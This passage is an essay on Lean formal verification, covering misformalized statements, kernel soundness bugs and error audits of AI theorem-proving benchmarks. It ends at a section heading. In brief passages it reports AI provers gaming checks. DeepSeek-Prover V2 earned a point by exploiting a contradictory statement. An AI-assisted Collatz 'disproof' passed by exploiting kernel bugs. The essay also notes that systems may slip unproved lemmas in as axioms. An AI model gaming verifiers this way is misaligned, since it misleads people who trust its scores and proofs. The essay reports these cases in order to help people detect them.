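# Kevin Buzzard on AI proofs and benchmarks whose formal statements are wrong

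## What a Lean check certifies

Kevin Buzzard is an algebraic number theorist and professor of pure mathematics at Imperial College London. Outside his field, people know him mostly for Lean, a programming language and proof checker in which mathematicians write statements and proofs as code. *The Future of Mathematics?* (2020) reported that his case for Lean had reached the *Notices* of the American Mathematical Society. He runs the Xena project, a blog and teaching effort for mathematicians who want to learn Lean. In *What is the point of computers?* (2021), he urged colleagues to learn such a language themselves, since no computer scientist was going to translate their specialties for them. He does not oppose AI in mathematics. Taylor's guest post *Lean for the working mathematician* (2026) describes how anyone with a subscription to a leading AI model can now verify a paper. In his introduction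 to the post, Buzzard wrote that in 2024 he would probably not have believed this. In *How to Formalize All of Mathematics*, Avigad, Buzzard and five colleagues (2026) are sympathetic to that goal but warn that a hasty effort could do lasting damage.

Buzzard warns about what people conclude from the words "checked in Lean". A Lean check certifies that a formal statement, the theorem as written in code, has a proof. Lean cannot test whether the formal statement is faithful, meaning that it says the same thing as the informal statement in ordinary mathematical language.

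### Statements, proofs and the kernel

In *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover*, Thomas Hales (2026) defines a formal proof as one that has been checked exhaustively, in practice by a program, down to the foundations of mathematics and the basic rules of logic. The formal proof of his own theorem on sphere packing, the Kepler conjecture, took about 20 work-years. Leonardo de Moura introduced Lean in 2013 while at Microsoft. In 2017 Mario Carneiro and Johannes Hölzl split off its mathematical library, Mathlib, which by Hales's count now holds nearly 300,000 theorems and over 100,000 definitions from more than 700 contributors. Human experts review what goes into Mathlib, so Buzzard treats its definitions as safe to build on.

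Lean checks a proof the same way whether a person or a language model wrote it. The kernel, a small core program, checks every step, and this check does not depend on the source of the proof being reliable.

A Lean theorem has a name, a statement and a proof. In a very small example from overreacted's *The Math Is Haunted*, the name is `two_eq_two`, the statement is `2 = 2`, and the proof goes after `:=`. The keyword `sorry` can stand in for a missing proof. One can also write a statement without a proof, as a named definition. Lean then checks only that the statement is well formed, for instance that a number appears where one is expected. It doesn't check whether the statement is true.

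Buzzard's example is Fermat's Last Theorem, which Andrew Wiles proved in the 1990s: no positive whole numbers a, b and c satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ when n is 3 or more. In his Xena post of November 12, 2026, *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), he defines the following statement and names it `FermatsLastTheorem`:

```
∀ a b c n : ℕ, n ≥ 3 → a^n + b^n ≠ c^n
```

The code expresses the statement that for all natural numbers a, b, c and n, if n is at least 3, then aⁿ + bⁿ does not equal cⁿ. This is false, because Lean's natural numbers, ℕ, include 0, and a = b = c = 0 with n = 3 gives 0 + 0 = 0. The code still compiles, because a false statement can be grammatical, but a proof of it will never compile.

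The post leaves the repair to the reader. It takes two more hypotheses:

```
def FermatsLastTheorem : Prop :=
  ∀ a b c n : ℕ, a > 0 → b > 0 → n ≥ 3 → a^n + b^n ≠ c^n
```

The conditions a > 0 and b > 0 are both necessary. Excluding only Buzzard's counterexample, in which all three numbers are 0, would leave the statement false, because 5³ + 0³ = 5³. A third condition, c > 0, would be redundant, because if a and b are positive, then aⁿ + bⁿ is positive and c cannot be 0.

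Buzzard says that any mathematician who reads Lean would catch this slip, but that other formal statements rest on thousands of lines of definitions, where a slip is much harder to see.

### Four ways to miss the theorem

A misformalization is a formal statement that means something different from the informal statement it is supposed to express. How much harm it does depends on what a proof of it would look like. Fermat's theorem can be misformalized in every relevant way.

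Buzzard's version of Fermat's Last Theorem is false. As long as Lean's logic is consistent and its kernel works, no proof of it exists, and an AI system could search for one indefinitely. Its negation can be proved by substituting 0, 0, 0 and 3. That proof exposes an error in the formal statement but has no mathematical value. Nobody would mistake it for a refutation of Fermat's Last Theorem, but the same kind of mistake would be much easier to make with a little-known open conjecture.

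A vacuous statement has hypotheses that contradict each other. Suppose the writer wants to put the three numbers in order and adds the conditions a < b, b < c and, by mistake, c < a. No numbers satisfy all three conditions. Lean will accept a proof that aⁿ + bⁿ ≠ cⁿ under these conditions, but it would also accept a proof that aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ, because anything follows from a contradiction. The proof is correct, but it doesn't establish the intended theorem. This mistake is harder to catch than a false statement, because failing to prove a false statement may lead somebody to check it.

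A formal statement can also be true and meaningful but weaker than intended. If a statement of Fermat's Last Theorem has n = 4 in place of n ≥ 3, it covers only a case that Fermat himself could prove. A Lean proof of it is valid, but proves only that case. Weaker statements like this occur without any intent to deceive. Buzzard reports that of the 290 OpenAI results that came with Lean code in October 2026, around 38 have code that does not state the paper's main theorem, and OpenAI never claimed that it did.

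In the last kind of misformalization, the formal statement is about something other than the intended theorem. Dividing Fermat's equation by cⁿ gives (a/c)ⁿ + (b/c)ⁿ = 1, so one could state his theorem as the claim that this sum is never 1 when a, b and c are positive, a and b are both smaller than c, and n is at least 3. On paper this is equivalent to the original. But in Lean, if a, b and c are natural numbers, the slash means division rounded down, so a/c and b/c are both 0. Although every symbol looks right, the statement reduces to 0 + 0 ≠ 1, which has nothing to do with Fermat's theorem and takes a line or so to prove.

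Rounding down is one of several conventions that mislead people. A Lean function must return a value of the right type for every input. No natural number is the answer to 3 − 5, so subtraction on the natural numbers stops at 0, and 3 − 5 = 0. Division by zero also returns 0 for natural numbers and, in Mathlib, for rational and real numbers. This looks alarming to a mathematician but does not make Lean inconsistent. The rule that (x/y)·y = x requires y ≠ 0, so nobody can use 1/0 = 0 to derive 1 = 0.

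These conventions are convenient for the person writing a proof, who does not have to show at every fraction that the denominator is nonzero. But the person writing a statement has to check carefully that the conventions don't change its meaning. For example, if the claim that two natural numbers a and b differ by at most 1 is written as a − b ≤ 1, it also holds when b exceeds a by a million. The claim that no real number x satisfies 1/x = 0 is false in Lean, because x = 0 is a counterexample. Similarly, a problem that asks for a number with some property involving a fraction may acquire a solution that no mathematician would accept.

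If the formal statement is faithful and Lean accepts the proof, the theorem is true, but the argument printed in the paper may still be wrong. In *Navier–Stokes Lost in Translation*, Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026) distinguish two tasks that are both called autoformalization, the translation of informal mathematics into formal code by AI. In the first, the AI system is given a faithful formal statement and has to prove it in Lean by any route. In the second, it has to translate a whole text, including its definitions and arguments, and preserve the meaning throughout. Success at the first task does not show that the written proof is correct, because the system may have filled a gap in it or proved the theorem another way. They cite OpenAI's Navier–Stokes result as an example, arguing that its Lean proof does not correspond to the one in prose. Such a mismatch is acceptable to someone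 who only wants to know whether the theorem holds, but not to a referee, who has to judge the written proof.

### Four questions for a repository

Buzzard's post gives four questions to ask of any Lean repository, especially one written by an AI system. The first is whether the Lean statement matches the informal statement, and the second is whether the code compiles. The third and fourth, as quoted in Artificial Wasteland's *The Footprint Moved*, are whether the code proves the theorem as stated and whether it exploits a bug in Lean's official kernel. Buzzard noted that for many papers in the OpenAI release, nobody had yet answered all four questions by mid-November, though he had no reason to expect that any would fail.

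Only the first question needs a reader who understands the mathematics. The size of AI-written code has made the second a practical obstacle, though it sounds trivial. When Anthropic asked Buzzard to look at its 13 million lines on Fermat's Last Theorem, his computer ran out of memory, and he declined to make any claim about the work until he could see it compile. The company lent him a machine with 96 cores and 500 gigabytes of memory, and the code compiled there. He ran his own attempt inside a sandbox, an isolated environment, because unknown code can in principle delete files.

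Code can compile and still fail to prove its headline theorem. The simplest way this happens is that a lemma the theorem depends on contains a `sorry`, which stands in for a missing proof. In the editor, Lean puts a blue double check mark beside a theorem once the kernel has accepted its proof, even if the proof relies on such a lemma. The remedy in the Lean reference manual is the command `#print axioms`, which lists every axiom a theorem depends on, directly or through its lemmas. Lean converts each `sorry` into an axiom named `sorryAx`, so any `sorry` the theorem depends on shows up in the list.

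Three names on that list are harmless because they belong to Lean's standard logic: `propext` (statements that imply each other are equal), `Quot.sound` (which lets one treat equivalent objects as equal) and `Classical.choice` (a form of the axiom of choice). Any other name needs an explanation. A system that could not prove a hard lemma might have declared it as an axiom. The code would still compile, but it would prove the theorem only on the assumption that the lemma is true.

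This is enough for what Lean's developers call "honest" code, whose author is trying to write a valid proof. They call code "malicious" if it is written to mislead the user or exploit a bug, and the current manual puts unreviewed AI-generated proofs in that category. Malicious code can interfere with the environment where the simpler checks run, or change what the theorem's symbols mean.

For such code they recommend Comparator, a tool that checks a submitted proof against a trusted statement. The person who wants the theorem writes a challenge file containing the full statement, with `sorry` in place of the proof. The other party supplies a solution file with the same statement and a proof. According to Lean's *Comparator* documentation, the tool builds both files in a sandbox and exports the results. It confirms that every definition used in the statement is identical in both files, so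 a solution cannot pass by redefining addition, for example. It then checks the axioms against a permitted list and replays the proof through the kernel. If every step succeeds, the submission proves exactly the statement in the challenge file.

That answers the third question about as well as software can, but it doesn't address the first. If the challenge file contains the rounded-down version of Fermat, Comparator will correctly certify a proof of that version. The manual lists human error in the trusted statement among the risks that remain after every recommended check.

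Even a carefully written file may not be enough when a challenge leaves a definition for the solver to fill in. In an example from the Comparator documentation, the solver must supply a proposition P and a proof that the Riemann hypothesis holds exactly when P does. The intended answer is "true" or "false", but the solver instead defines P to be the Riemann hypothesis, which makes the proof immediate. Solutions of this type therefore always need a further check, possibly by a human.

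### When the kernel accepts a wrong proof

Buzzard's fourth question concerns soundness bugs, which are flaws that let the kernel accept an invalid proof, even when the formal statement is faithful. They differ from misformalizations, where the proof is valid but proves the wrong statement. Better kernels help only with soundness bugs.

The best-documented case dates from July 2026. The Collatz conjecture says that if you halve a number when it is even, triple it and add 1 when it is odd, and keep repeating this, you always reach 1. On July 25 Ramana Kumar published a "disproof", made with AI assistance, that contained no `sorry` and that Lean accepted. Three days later Kiran Gopinathan reduced it to a short proof of `False`, a proposition from which every other follows. de Moura (2026) says in *Postmortem for Kernel Soundness Bug #14576* that the developers pushed a fix within an hour of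 Gopinathan's report.

The fault was in how the kernel handled nested inductive types. An inductive type is defined by listing the ways to build its data, and it is nested when the type being defined also occurs inside another type. The kernel generates an auxiliary type to process such a definition. This step dropped any parameter that the data itself did not use, and the kernel never checked it. An ill-formed expression in that position was enough to derive `False`. Ordinary Lean code could not trigger the fault, because the front end, which processes code before it reaches the kernel, catches the bad expression. The exploit used a program that passed the definition directly to the kernel. According to the Lean release notes (2026) for the fix, Comparator did not protect against it.

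Kumar's file also passed a second kernel, a version of nanoda that was about a week old. Nanoda is written in Rust and is independent of the official kernel. De Moura explains that nanoda did check the spot that the official kernel missed, but had an unrelated bug, which its developers had already fixed. He says the proof exploited both bugs. Kumar thinks the timing was a coincidence, though he cannot rule out that the AI model had seen the report of the nanoda bug.

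Lawrence Paulson, who created the rival proof assistant Isabelle, objects in *Why is it all in the kernel?* (2026) that Lean's design puts too much into the kernel. He adds that he knows of no case in which an independent checker caught a soundness error that a proof assistant's own kernel had missed. Two days later de Moura had a partial reply. An OpenAI researcher, using an AI model specialized in security, had found several more mistakes in the official kernel, and nanoda caught all of them. Because the researcher was deliberately looking for mistakes, this shows that a second kernel would have stopped such proofs, but not that one has yet stopped a false theorem on its way to publication. Another bug appeared in September, when the security firm Trail of Bits showed a bogus check mark beside Fermat's Last Theorem in Lean 4.33.1, in *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin*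 (2026).

All of these were programming errors. There is less reason to doubt the logic that the kernel implements. Lean rests on type theory, in which every expression has a type and the self-referring set behind Russell's paradox is a syntax error. Most mathematicians learned set theory instead, and Hales reassures them by pointing to a 1997 paper by Benjamin Werner. It shows how to translate set theory into a type theory like Lean's, and a version of that type theory back into set theory with some additional axioms about very large infinite sets. *Reflections on Trusting Lean* (Bresolin and Mamino, 2026) makes the match more exact. It shows that a statement in the language of second-order arithmetic is provable in Lean's logic exactly when it is provable in set theory with those additional axioms. That language covers whole numbers and sets of them, so it can express both Fermat's Last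 Theorem and the Collatz conjecture.

That leaves errors in the implementation. To help catch them, Lean has shipped with four additional kernels since October 2026, and a single command rechecks a project with all of them (de Moura, 2026, *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels*). One of the four, con-leche, comes with a proof of its own consistency, which Anthropic's Claude models wrote under close human supervision. The official Lean kernel checked this proof, which assumes that the underlying set theory is consistent. A fault in the compiler that builds con-leche could still let a bad proof through, so the developers added a version in Rust, where the same fault is very unlikely to recur.

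## Errors in the formal statements of AI benchmarks

A Lean benchmark for AI is a list of formal statements without proofs, and a model earns a point for each statement it proves. If a statement is misformalized, a model can earn the point without solving the original problem, or miss it because the formal statement has no proof. Even so, people tend to treat the scores as beyond dispute because the kernel checks every proof.

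Buzzard has found errors of this kind, though few details are public. In Project Numina's *LiveLeanTriathlon* (2025), the developers thank him and Kim Morrison, a Lean developer, for identifying formalization errors but do not list them. The benchmark has 110 statements, from undergraduate to research level. Cao, Qiu and colleagues explain in *Live Lean Triathlon* that they wrote the statements by hand and then had an AI agent try to prove them. When an attempt failed because of a mistake in the statement, they corrected the statement. They have complete proofs for 41 of the 110. These proofs rule out false statements, though not vacuous ones, and the other 69 statements could still be false.

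Buzzard also caught an error in a count of formal proofs. On July 31, 2025, Bolton Bailey opened the thread *Discussion of NuminaMath-LEAN* (Bailey, 2025) on Zulip, the Lean community's chat site, about a new Numina dataset. Buzzard asked whether all 35,000 of its formalized proofs were free of `sorry`. About 2,000 contained it, and Bailey changed the announcement to count only complete proofs.

The detailed lists of faulty statements come almost entirely from other people, most of them on the same chat site.

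### CombiBench

Numina and the Chinese company Moonshot AI built CombiBench, a set of 100 combinatorics problems from competitions and textbooks. Junqi Liu announced it in *CombiBench* on April 28, 2025. Within hours Jason Rute, who keeps a checklist for people who build Lean benchmarks, asked what the team had done to prevent translation mistakes. Bhavik Mehta replied that he had looked at three problems and found obvious mistakes in two. Zhengying Liu, another member of the team, answered that at least two reviewers had checked every problem before the release. He asked Mehta where the errors were, but Mehta declined to do unpaid work for an AI company.

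Rute then published his own check of the first three problems and counted two and a half errors. In one problem, the midpoint of every pair of 997 points in the plane is colored red, and the task is to show that there are at least 1,991 red points. The formal statement was false because it did not require the 997 points to be distinct, and if they all coincide, there is only one red point. The half error was a lopsided definition in another problem, though the rest of that problem's statement seemed to compensate for it.

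The remaining error made a statement vacuous. The problem, `balticway_2015_p7`, is about a club whose board members have all had tea with one another. The formal version represents the members as points in a graph and joins two points if those members have had tea together. It assumes that every pair of board members is joined, including each member paired with herself. But no point in such a graph can be joined to itself, so this assumption contradicts the definition of a graph. Rute added that the theorem can only be proved from this contradiction, because its conclusion also requires points to be joined to themselves.

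He also looked at the last problem in the set, `usamo_2000_p4`, which is to find the smallest n such that any n squares of a chessboard include three that form a right triangle. As he read the formal version, its answer was instead the size of the smallest set that contains a right triangle, which is 3.

Joseph Myers, who had been a coordinator at the International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO), looked at problems he knew from that work, including Problem 4 of 2018. In that problem, Amy and Ben take turns placing stones on the 400 points whose coordinates are whole numbers from 1 to 20. Amy goes first and places red stones, no two of which may be exactly √5 apart. Ben can place his blue stones on any free point. The game ends when a player cannot move, and the task is to find the largest number of red stones Amy can guarantee.

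Two of these points are √5 apart if they differ by 1 in one coordinate and by 2 in the other, since 1² + 2² = 5. That is a knight's move in chess, and a knight always lands on a square of the other color. Amy can therefore keep to the 200 points of one color without breaking the rule. Ben can take at most half of these, so she gets at least 100. He has a strategy that holds her to 100, so the answer is 100.

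The CombiBench version put the points in ℝ × ℝ, the pairs of real numbers. Myers pointed out that this gives the wrong distance, because Mathlib measures distance in ℝ × ℝ by the larger of the two coordinate differences. For example, the points (1, 1) and (2, 3) are 2 apart instead of √5. Between points with whole-number coordinates, this distance is always a whole number, so it is never √5 and the rule has no effect. The players fill the board and Amy places 200 stones, so a formal statement that gives 100 as the maximum is false.

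Myers found the same wrong distance in two more IMO problems and apparently in a textbook exercise. Junqi Liu replied that the team had considered the issue and chosen this version for reasons he did not give, but would discuss it again.

One problem from the 2022 European Girls' Mathematical Olympiad is to determine when the number of ways to cover a board with dominoes is odd. The formal version numbered the dominoes and distinguished the two halves of each one. It counted every covering with m dominoes m!·2ᵐ times, so the count is always even.

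By then the three critics had found about one error for each problem they had examined. Morrison called this "statistical evidence that almost everything is wrong" and argued that outsiders should conclude the same about the problems nobody outside the team had examined. Myers agreed after checking several more problems, and thought the errors probably invalidated the leaderboard.

The sample is too weak to support "almost everything". Mehta never named his three problems, which may overlap with Rute's, and Myers chose problems he already knew. One error per problem is also an average, and nobody reported any errors in some problems. Still, each critic found serious errors by looking at only a few problems, even though the benchmark had passed two reviews.

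Junqi Liu said that the team had corrected the errors Rute listed, would check every problem over the next two weeks, and would try to prove the statements where possible. At least some of these repairs were made. *Faults in Our Formal Benchmarking* (Ammanamanchi, Bhat and Biderman, 2026) prints the old and new versions of the midpoint problem. The new version requires the points to be distinct. It also no longer counts each point as the midpoint between itself and itself, an error Rute had not mentioned.

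### ProverBench and FormalMATH

Two more benchmarks came out within two weeks of CombiBench, and readers quickly found errors in both. In *ProverBench*, Rute (2025) started a discussion of 325 problems that DeepSeek had released with its model DeepSeek-Prover V2. Niels Voss found errors in all of the first three problems he looked at.

Alex Meiburg noticed that roughly a third of the dataset used axioms, many of them incorrectly. One problem concerns an additive function T from pairs of integers to integers, with T(1, 0) = 3 and T(0, 1) = −5. The file included axioms that every additive function takes these values. Eric Wieser applied the first axiom to the function that is always 0, which gives 0 = 3. A model could use that contradiction to prove the problem.

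On May 9, Zhouliang Yu (2025) announced 5,560 "formally verified" statements in *FormalMATH Benchmarking Formal Mathematical Reasoning of LLM*. Rute found an error in about the fourth problem he read. The problem compares the set M of numbers a² + 1 with the set N of numbers b² − 4b + 5, where a and b are positive whole numbers. Every number in M is also in N, because setting b = a + 2 turns the second formula into the first. For example, 2 is in M with a = 1 and in N with b = 3.

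The formal version used natural numbers, for which Lean evaluates 9 − 12 as 0. With b = 3, 9 − 12 + 5 therefore equals 5 instead of 2. No other b gives 2 either, so the formal statement is false.

Yu's team had said that 12 experts at the level of IMO medalists checked the statements. Myers asked how much Lean the experts knew, how many of them had checked each statement, and how many errors they had found. Nobody answered him in the thread.

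### How wrong statements change scores

The clearest case of an undeserved point comes from miniF2F, an older set of 488 competition problems. In Rute's thread, Thomas Zhu reported that DeepSeek-Prover V2 had exploited an error in `mathd_algebra_275`. The problem is to find r⁶ˣ⁺² given that r³ˣ⁻³ = 1/5, where r is the fourth root of 11. Squaring the given equation and multiplying by r⁸ = 121 gives the answer, 121/25.

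The formal version used 11 to the power 1/4 for the fourth root. Sébastien Gouëzel explained in the thread that Lean interpreted this 1/4 as a division of natural numbers, which equals 0. The root becomes 11⁰ = 1, every power of it is also 1, and the hypothesis reduces to the false equation 1 = 1/5, so the statement is vacuous. DeepSeek-Prover V2 derived its answer from this contradiction, while the rival Kimina-Prover did not solve the problem. Zhu suspected that DeepSeek's model had learned to exploit such errors during training, though a single example cannot establish that. The company Harmonic had already fixed the statement in its own version of miniF2F. Zhu sent a correction to the Kimina team, who accepted it the same day.

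A false statement has the opposite effect, because it adds an impossible problem to the test. Ammanamanchi and colleagues measured this with 20 problems from four datasets. A program had proved that each problem's statement contained an error. DeepSeek-Prover-V2-7B and Kimina-Prover-8B solved none of them. After the researchers corrected the statements by hand, DeepSeek-Prover solved three and Kimina-Prover solved two. The gain is small because the corrected problems were still hard for these models.

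Both effects can occur in the same benchmark. Ospanov, Farnia and Yousefzadeh (2025), in *miniF2F-Lean Revisited*, corrected miniF2F and tested five provers on the old and new versions. In the simpler of their two new versions, DeepSeek-Prover-V2-7B fell from 73.4% to 68.1% on the 244 test problems, or from 179 solved problems to 166. The changes by type of error account for nearly all of this:

| Statements in the original test set | Number | Solved before | Solved after |
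|---|---|---|---|
| Unprovable | 13 | 0 | 5 |
| Simplified | 40 | 36 | 29 |
| Excessively simplified | 45 | 37 | 27 |

The model gained 5 problems and lost 17, so the errors had inflated its score overall. All five provers scored lower on the corrected test set. But a change of a few points is a poor measure of the extent of the errors, because their effects on the score partly cancel.

Misformalization also inflates the scores of systems that translate problems into Lean when another AI model judges the translations. Ospanov and colleagues gave one such system, Herald, up to 128 attempts at each miniF2F test problem. The automated judge accepted 97.5% of its translations, while human Lean experts accepted 62.7%.

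### What the audits counted

Published error rates differ widely, largely because the audits count different things. Ospanov and colleagues compared each formal statement in miniF2F with the problem in ordinary language and treated any discrepancy as an error, including formal statements that contain an answer the contestant was supposed to find. By this standard, more than half of the 488 problems had discrepancies, but only 16 were unprovable. The researchers corrected over 300 Lean statements.

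miniF2F-v2, published in November 2025, is a repair of the whole miniF2F benchmark and has two versions. One keeps many of the simplifications but changes the wording of the problems to match. The other restores the original competition tasks, including the multiple-choice options. The paper also reports a Lean proof of every statement.

ProofNet, a set of undergraduate textbook problems, has been repaired several times. In *ProofNet fix* (2024), Auguste Poiroux estimated that more than 25% of its formal statements differed in meaning from the originals, and he released a corrected version, ProofNet#. Ammanamanchi and colleagues found that provers scored lower after the weakened statements were repaired, as they had on miniF2F.

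*Ground False*, a later audit presented at the machine-learning conference ICML in 2026, found a much higher error rate. Of the 367 ProofNet statements it examined, 104 were mathematically false and another 100 were unfaithful without being false, for a total of 56%. Because of the false statements, even a perfect prover could score no more than 72%. The researchers used Lean checks, an AI judge and human review to produce a corrected benchmark, ProofNet-Verified. They applied the same method to six other benchmarks and found that between 4.8% and 60.0% of the statements were unfaithful, depending on the benchmark. They attribute most of this variation to how carefully people had assembled each benchmark.

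Ammanamanchi and colleagues, also at ICML 2026, ran automatic checkers on 13 released versions of miniF2F, ProofNet, FormalMATH, CombiBench and ProverBench, which contain 10,318 problems in total. The checkers produced 4,833 findings, most of which are warnings rather than errors. For example, a checker reports a division if it cannot prove that the denominator is nonzero, but the problem may rule out zero in a way the checker misses.

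Only 398 findings are mechanically certified, meaning that a program can confirm a serious fault such as a counterexample, contradictory hypotheses or an improper axiom. Half of these, 199, are axioms in ProverBench. Seven of the 13 benchmark versions are of miniF2F, so the total can count the same error several times. The researchers warn against reading the counts as error rates. They published their checkers and corrected snapshots of the datasets, but did not fully repair any benchmark.

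Their results also conflict with an earlier one. They list eight certified faults in each version of miniF2F-v2, including three counterexamples. A statement cannot have both a counterexample and a valid proof, so either the teams used different files or one of them made a mistake.

The certified count also misses most unfaithful statements. In the original ProofNet, the checkers certified five faults, while *Ground False* reports 204 unfaithful statements in its copy. *ProofPatch* (2026) measured this gap on statements that were already labelled. Its automatic tests looked for counterexamples, contradictory hypotheses and hypotheses that a proof does not need, and caught only 5 to 8% of the unfaithful statements. The rest were true and consistent but about the wrong thing, which a reader could discover only by comparing them with the original problem.

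Human labels are not a perfect standard either. ProofNetVerif contains 3,752 pairs of formal statements, and people judged whether one statement in each pair was faithful to the original problem. *SemantEq* (2026) reviewed pairs from ProofNetVerif's test set that had passed this check and changed 102 labels to "not equivalent". Some of those changes may reflect a stricter standard, since the review asked whether the two formal statements were equivalent.

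Corrected benchmarks do not always replace the old ones. Harmonic had repaired many miniF2F statements by 2025, but Rute said that researchers avoided its version because it divided the problems into training and test sets differently. Researchers often do not report which version they used, according to Ammanamanchi and colleagues, so two published miniF2F scores may not be comparable.

Newer collections of research mathematics have the same problem. *A dataset of formalised theorem statements from the Annals of Mathematics* (2026) contains 50 theorems from a leading journal. People wrote and reviewed the formal statements, but several later audits with AI models found mistakes in 11 of them. In seven other cases, the original Annals paper had left out an assumption, usually a trivial one, that the theorem needed to be true. The team fixed all of these before releasing the dataset. The dataset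 paper also reports that FormalConjectures, a collection of 3,604 formal statements, had accepted 511 corrections of misformalizations by October 2, 2026, about one for every seven statements.

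## Is human review of statements the bottleneck?

AI systems can now write Lean proofs far faster than people can read them, and the kernel checks those proofs without human help. That seems to leave one slow step, which is making sure that the formal statements are faithful. Buzzard gives most of the argument for this in his Xena post of November 12, 2026. In full, it has four premises:

1. The kernel cannot judge what a statement means. Buzzard says this outright.
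2. A person therefore has to compare the formal statement with the intended theorem. Buzzard says this about one case, the classification of finite simple groups, where he thinks nobody can be sure of the statement without human checking.
3. At research level, the comparison can mean reading long chains of definitions. Buzzard says this too, but he blames gaps in the current libraries, so the problem need not be permanent.
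4. Few people know both Lean and the relevant field well enough to do the reading. This premise is a reconstruction. Buzzard says only that he has not met anyone who claims to have done it for the sporadic simple groups.

The conclusion that human review is the bottleneck is also a reconstruction. Buzzard thinks a Lean expert can usually compare a formal statement with the informal one easily, so for him the difficulty lies in the exceptions. In *Moonshine Conjecture Formalized*, Guu (2026) goes further, arguing that proofs are becoming easy to produce while maintainers who can judge what a library's definitions mean are scarce.

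### Statements that rest on thousands of lines

One of Buzzard's exceptions is the Hodge conjecture, which concerns smooth shapes defined by polynomial equations over the complex numbers. Topologists attach objects called cohomology classes to such a shape. According to the conjecture, every class of a certain type is a combination, with rational coefficients, of classes that come from smaller shapes of the same kind. Stating this in Lean requires the cycle class map, which sends a smaller shape to its class, and Mathlib doesn't have it. A proposed statement for Google DeepMind's *Formal Conjectures* therefore uses more than 10,000 lines of code beyond Mathlib.

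The other is the classification of finite simple groups. A group is a collection of symmetries, such as the 24 rotations of a cube, and the finite simple groups are the building blocks of all finite groups. The classification lists them: the cyclic groups of prime order, the alternating groups on at least five symbols, sixteen infinite families of groups of Lie type, and 26 sporadic groups that belong to no family. On October 26, Axiom's *Formalizing the Enormous Theorem* (2026) announced a Lean proof about 43.1 million lines long.

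Nobody needs to read that proof to trust it. But the statement is in a file in Tau Ceti, an AI-generated library, and that file imports over 250,000 lines. Buzzard estimates that about 5,600 of them are crucial because they contain the definitions, including those of the sporadic groups, most of which Mathlib lacks.

This is only weak evidence that few people could do the checking. Buzzard wrote 17 days after the announcement, and a small team could read 5,600 lines. Axiom also had people with suitable skills. *The Classification of Finite Simple Groups, formalized in Lean* (Cureton, Ilin and colleagues) lists four core contributors, including Bhavik Mehta and Niels Voss, who had found mistakes in CombiBench and ProverBench.

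The length of a proof has little to do with the difficulty of reviewing its statement. Anthropic's proof of Fermat's Last Theorem takes 13 million lines, but as Guu points out, anyone can quickly inspect the theorem's formal statement, because it involves only positive whole numbers, addition, powers and equality.

### The Annals Challenge

In 2025 Buzzard advertised four postdoctoral positions to formalize the statements of recent theorems, but not their proofs. He expected the work to produce a hard test for AI systems. It would also force the team to formalize the definitions that current research uses, which would make Mathlib more relevant to researchers.

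The funder, Renaissance Philanthropy, describes a dataset of hundreds of statements from top journals in *A Dataset of Modern Formalized Theorem Statements*. In August 2026 the team released 50, all from the *Annals of Mathematics*. Buzzard announced them in Xena's *The Annals Challenge* and challenged other people to state more theorems. He said that getting from about 20% of the journal's recent papers to anywhere near 100% was a formidable task.

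*A dataset of formalised theorem statements from the Annals of Mathematics* describes how its team read all 207 papers that the journal had published since 2020 and rated how hard it would be to state each main theorem. A rating of 1 meant that Mathlib already had every definition, and a 5 meant that the definitions alone would be a major research project. Over ten months the team wrote statements by hand, starting with the easiest. They added new definitions to Mathlib, except those of interest only for one paper.

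AI systems have the task of proving the 50 statements. Since August 17 anyone has been able to submit proofs to lean-eval, a public leaderboard where Comparator checks them. By October 2 it had accepted proofs of 40:

| Difficulty of stating the theorem | Papers | Statements written | Statements proved |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40 | 36 | 28 |
| 2 | 37 | 11 | 11 |
| 3 | 56 | 3 | 1 |
| 4 | 44 | 0 | 0 |
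| 5 | 30 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | 207 | 50 | 40 |

Axiom's system had proved all 40, and the next best entry had proved 34. People took ten months to write 50 statements, and AI systems proved most of them in under seven weeks. This fits the bottleneck argument, but the comparison is rough because the ten months included work on new definitions, the theorems already had published proofs, and the leaderboard set no limits on computing power or human help.

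The results also suggest a different bottleneck. Most of the other 157 papers have no formal statement to review because nobody has written the definitions it would need. The team wrote formal statements for 8 of 13 papers in combinatorics but only 8 of 54 in algebraic geometry, and none of the 16 on topological groups and Lie groups. In several areas, including symplectic geometry and the theory of Shimura varieties, the team says it's often essentially impossible to state theorems in Lean at present.

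The project does support the premise that a reviewer has to know the field. Papers often rely on unwritten conventions that experts share. For instance, a "solution" of a differential equation may satisfy it in the ordinary sense or be one of several kinds of weak solution, and the paper doesn't always make clear which. The team sometimes had to ask the papers' authors what they meant.

### A proof as evidence for its statement

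Buzzard himself gives the best reply to the argument. In his November Xena post, he writes that "by far the strongest evidence" for Axiom's statement of the classification is that Axiom's code proves it.

The theorem has the form "every finite simple group is on this list". Suppose the definition of the Monster, the largest sporadic group, mistakenly describes some other group. Then the real Monster is a finite simple group that is not on the list, so the statement is false. As long as the kernel works, Lean cannot accept a proof of it. The same is true if the list leaves out a group altogether. A proof therefore rules out any mistake that removes a simple group from the list.

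It does not rule out mistakes that make the list too broad. Suppose somebody defines a group of Lie type as any group of matrices over a finite field. Every finite group fits this description, up to relabeling, because one can write permutations as matrices of zeros and ones. The theorem would be true, easy to prove and worthless. A family only slightly too broad can also do harm. If it contained the Monster, the theorem would remain provable even with a wrong definition of the Monster.

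For the sporadic groups, though, the proof is very good evidence that their definitions are right. Suppose the list has 26 sporadic entries, each a single group, and the infinite families are defined correctly. The 26 real sporadic groups must then all appear among those 26 entries, so every entry is one of them. At worst, some are listed under each other's names. The proof therefore tests the definitions that Buzzard says nobody has checked, and a reviewer could concentrate on the families of Lie type.

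The length of Axiom's proof is weaker evidence. A trivial statement would not need a proof of 43.1 million lines, but the agents started from a blueprint of the published proof and may never have looked for a shorter one.

For many other theorems, a proof is weaker evidence that the formal statement is correct. Guu describes a case in version 1.06 of a Lean library on vertex operator algebras, which are algebraic structures from mathematical physics. John Conway and Simon Norton conjectured that each element of the Monster has an associated function whose symmetries form a group they specified. The library's theorem states that suitable groups exist but doesn't identify them with the ones Conway and Norton specified. Its proof is valid, and nothing in it would alert a reader to the difference.

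An open conjecture has no proof to use as evidence. The maintainers of *Formal Conjectures* warn contributors that formalizing statements without proofs is inherently hard.

### Ways to reduce the reading

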